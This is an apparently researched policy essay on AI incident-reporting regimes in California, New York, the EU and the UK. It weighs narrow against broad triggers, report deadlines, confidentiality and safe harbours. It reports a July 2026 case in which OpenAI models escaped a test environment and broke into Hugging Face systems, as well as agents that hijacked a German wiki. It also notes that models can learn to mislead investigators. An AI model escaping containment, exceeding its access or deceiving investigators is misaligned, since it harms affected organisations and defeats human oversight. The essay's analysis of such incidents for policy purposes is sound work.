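| US federal law | No general duty | No breach, and no cybersecurity incident |
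| Online safety law in the UK, EU and US | No general duty to report the incident | The duties concern risk, removal or both |

The result in California would be the same for ten million images. If each image did $10,000 of damage, the total would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but the law counts only damage to property, and only if the model helped with a weapon, acted without human oversight or escaped control. Because a person requested each of these images, the law excludes this kind of harm, however many victims there are.

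Article 55 comes closest to requiring a report. Digitally undressing someone without consent plausibly breaches data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and the Code lists non-consensual intimate images among the risks that developers should consider. The company could argue that its model falls below the computing threshold, as an image model well might. It could also argue that the Act's duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models, whereas much smaller models can undress people too. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code urged the Commission to read the duties this way. This second argument seems weaker once the harm has happened, because a serious incident is defined by the harm the system caused, regardless of how advanced the system was.

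Online safety law covers much of the rest. The UK requires platforms that carry the images to assess the risk of them, and the EU requires the same of very large platforms. Platforms must also remove the images on the terms described earlier. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok is an example. But these laws mostly concern platforms where people share images, and they do not require a company to report an incident to the regulator within a set number of days. The regulator may learn of it from the newspapers, as happened with Grok. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting services to tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but that would cover a few of the 100,000 cases at most. A US provider that knew of even one image showing a child would have to report it to the CyberTipline, but images of adults create no such duty.

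The EU's new ban on tools that make such images may matter more to the company than any reporting rule. According to Orrick, it covers systems designed to make them, as well as general systems where such images are foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. An English-only filter would be hard to defend as an adequate safeguard. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the ban covers the sale, launch and use of these systems. A company that reports its 100,000 images to the AI Office would now also give it evidence that the company broke the ban.

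### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

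California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The outcomes differed because the Code defines a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, while California's definition generally requires deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

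It may have been partly luck that the EU received a report on the hijacked German wiki. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to one gap. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If an unreleased model had acted alone, a company could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

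TNW's article is about a second report that OpenAI filed, on agents that took over a German wiki. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report fell under. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

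### Narrow or broad triggers

A break-in by AI agents and a flood of sexual images both fall below California's reporting threshold. Supporters of narrow triggers would not consider that a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that serious ones get overlooked, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so their figures can't be compared. It would leave near misses and lesser incidents to voluntary sharing. The forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, but volume is a real problem. An assistant that gives 50 harmful answers an hour would generate 1,200 reports a day if each one had to be reported.

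GovAI wants mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its best argument is that the public learned about the recent break-ins from researchers, evaluators, the affected companies and the developers themselves, even though reporting laws already existed. A near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster while there is still time to repair it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have.

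Much of the volume problem disappears if the law counts causes instead of outputs. The photo app's weekend is then one incident with one report, and so are the pharmacy's nine days of wrong doses. A law could also require only a few lines about a near miss and a full account of a disaster. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a mandatory system for defined incidents, a voluntary one for everything else, and a simple form for the public. This seems better than a single threshold, provided somebody reads the voluntary reports.

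### Fast or complete reports

The forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the form is written for a company that already knows the root cause. Investigators may need weeks to explain an AI failure, and an early guess can send other companies looking for the wrong fault. Speed also matters, because other companies may have the same fault. If a second image app makes pictures at the rate in the example, about 14,300 a day, it will add about 43,000 in the three days New York allows and about 214,000 in the 15 days California allows.

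The Code shows that a law can get both a quick report and an explanation of the cause, because it asks first for what the company already knows and leaves the cause for later. California and New York also let developers amend their reports. The more serious weakness in both states' laws is that officials may pass a report to other government bodies but are not required to warn other developers. If other developers aren't warned, a three-day report protects the second app's victims no better than a fifteen-day one. GovAI would require that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

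### Confidential or public records

Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. A detailed report can reveal trade secrets, name people whose pictures are circulating, or show attackers how to repeat the incident. Companies will also report more frankly to a regulator if their reports aren't made public. The public instead gets an anonymised summary once a year.

An anonymized summary may contain little useful information. The Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its rules for advanced models. With so few companies, any detail that makes an incident worth studying may also identify the company, and officials would have to omit such details to keep the summary anonymous.

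In software security, each vulnerability gets a public CVE record, but the method of attack can be withheld until customers have a fix. An authority could similarly publish a short entry for each AI incident, giving the product, the dates, the kind of harm and whether the company has contained it, while keeping the prompts and the technical analysis confidential. The company would lose some privacy, but that is reasonable when an incident has already harmed thousands of people.

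### Learning or blame

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents without assigning blame. Pilots and others report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and the regulator can still use evidence from other sources.

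GovAI proposes trying a similar safe harbour to encourage early, candid reports. The Code already states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator can still act on the facts. The case for more protection is strongest where the company has most to lose. With the ban on undressing tools in force, a lawyer might well advise the owner of an image app to look for reasons why its incident is not reportable. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) likewise argues that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

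Unlike a pilot, who earns nothing from a mistake, an AI company may have earned subscription revenue from the feature that caused the harm. A general amnesty would let the company keep that revenue and escape the penalty. A safer arrangement would reduce fines for companies that report promptly and honestly, but not for those that knew of the harm and carried on. Victims would keep their right to sue.

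GovAI pairs its safe harbour with firmer duties. It proposes independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks that developers have made the changes they promised. It also calls for more reliable ways to establish whose agent did what. CSET proposes an independent investigative agency, separate from the regulator that imposes fines. That separation would encourage candour, but no AI incident regime described here has it.

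### Beyond the largest models

The American laws are based on the assumption that the systems that took the most computing power to train are the most dangerous. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, disagree. They cite June 2026 research from the University of Toronto showing that AI models anyone can download could drive a computer worm that changes its methods as it spreads. They argue that a law should be based on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

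They also note that the developer of an open-weight model often cannot see incidents involving copies of it, so the duty to report should extend along the supply chain to the companies that deploy those copies. Harmful images strengthen this argument, because an app that undresses people in photos can run on a modified copy of an old image generator trained with far less computing power than any of the thresholds. A law about frontier models would not apply to the developer or the app's owner, so the owner would have no duty to report, and the developer has no logs of the app's use.

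A wider duty to report could also cover trivial errors, so regulators would need a test based on harm. A pharmacy chain can reasonably be asked to report nine days of wrong doses, but a shop whose chatbot misstates its opening hours cannot. Matias and Zhang warn that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so reports from different companies may not be comparable. They also warn that training can reward a model for misleading the people who test or investigate it, so an investigator can't rely on the model's account of what happened.

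### Public incident databases

Anyone can already look up AI incidents without waiting for a yearly summary. The AI Incident Database gathers press reports and groups reports of the same event under one number. AIAAIC, an independent project, collects incidents and controversies. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning the news. AVID catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, which makes it the closest of the four to the CVE list of security vulnerabilities.

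Researchers learned most of what they know about incidents in general from these databases, including who gets hurt and how organisations respond. The databases also have a small part in the official system, because the Code directs developers to check them, along with police reports, news and social media, for signs that their models have done harm. A developer could learn from a database that a customer's product is failing, even if the customer never reported it to the developer.

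A database entry cannot replace a report to an authority. An editor working from newspaper articles can't see the logs or tell whether an incident produced forty pictures or forty thousand. Near misses rarely make the news. An incident number identifies an event, whereas a CVE number identifies a fault, so two apps that fail because of the same model may appear as unrelated incidents. The databases are most complete for events that were already public, and none would include nine days of wrong doses that no parent recognised as wrong.
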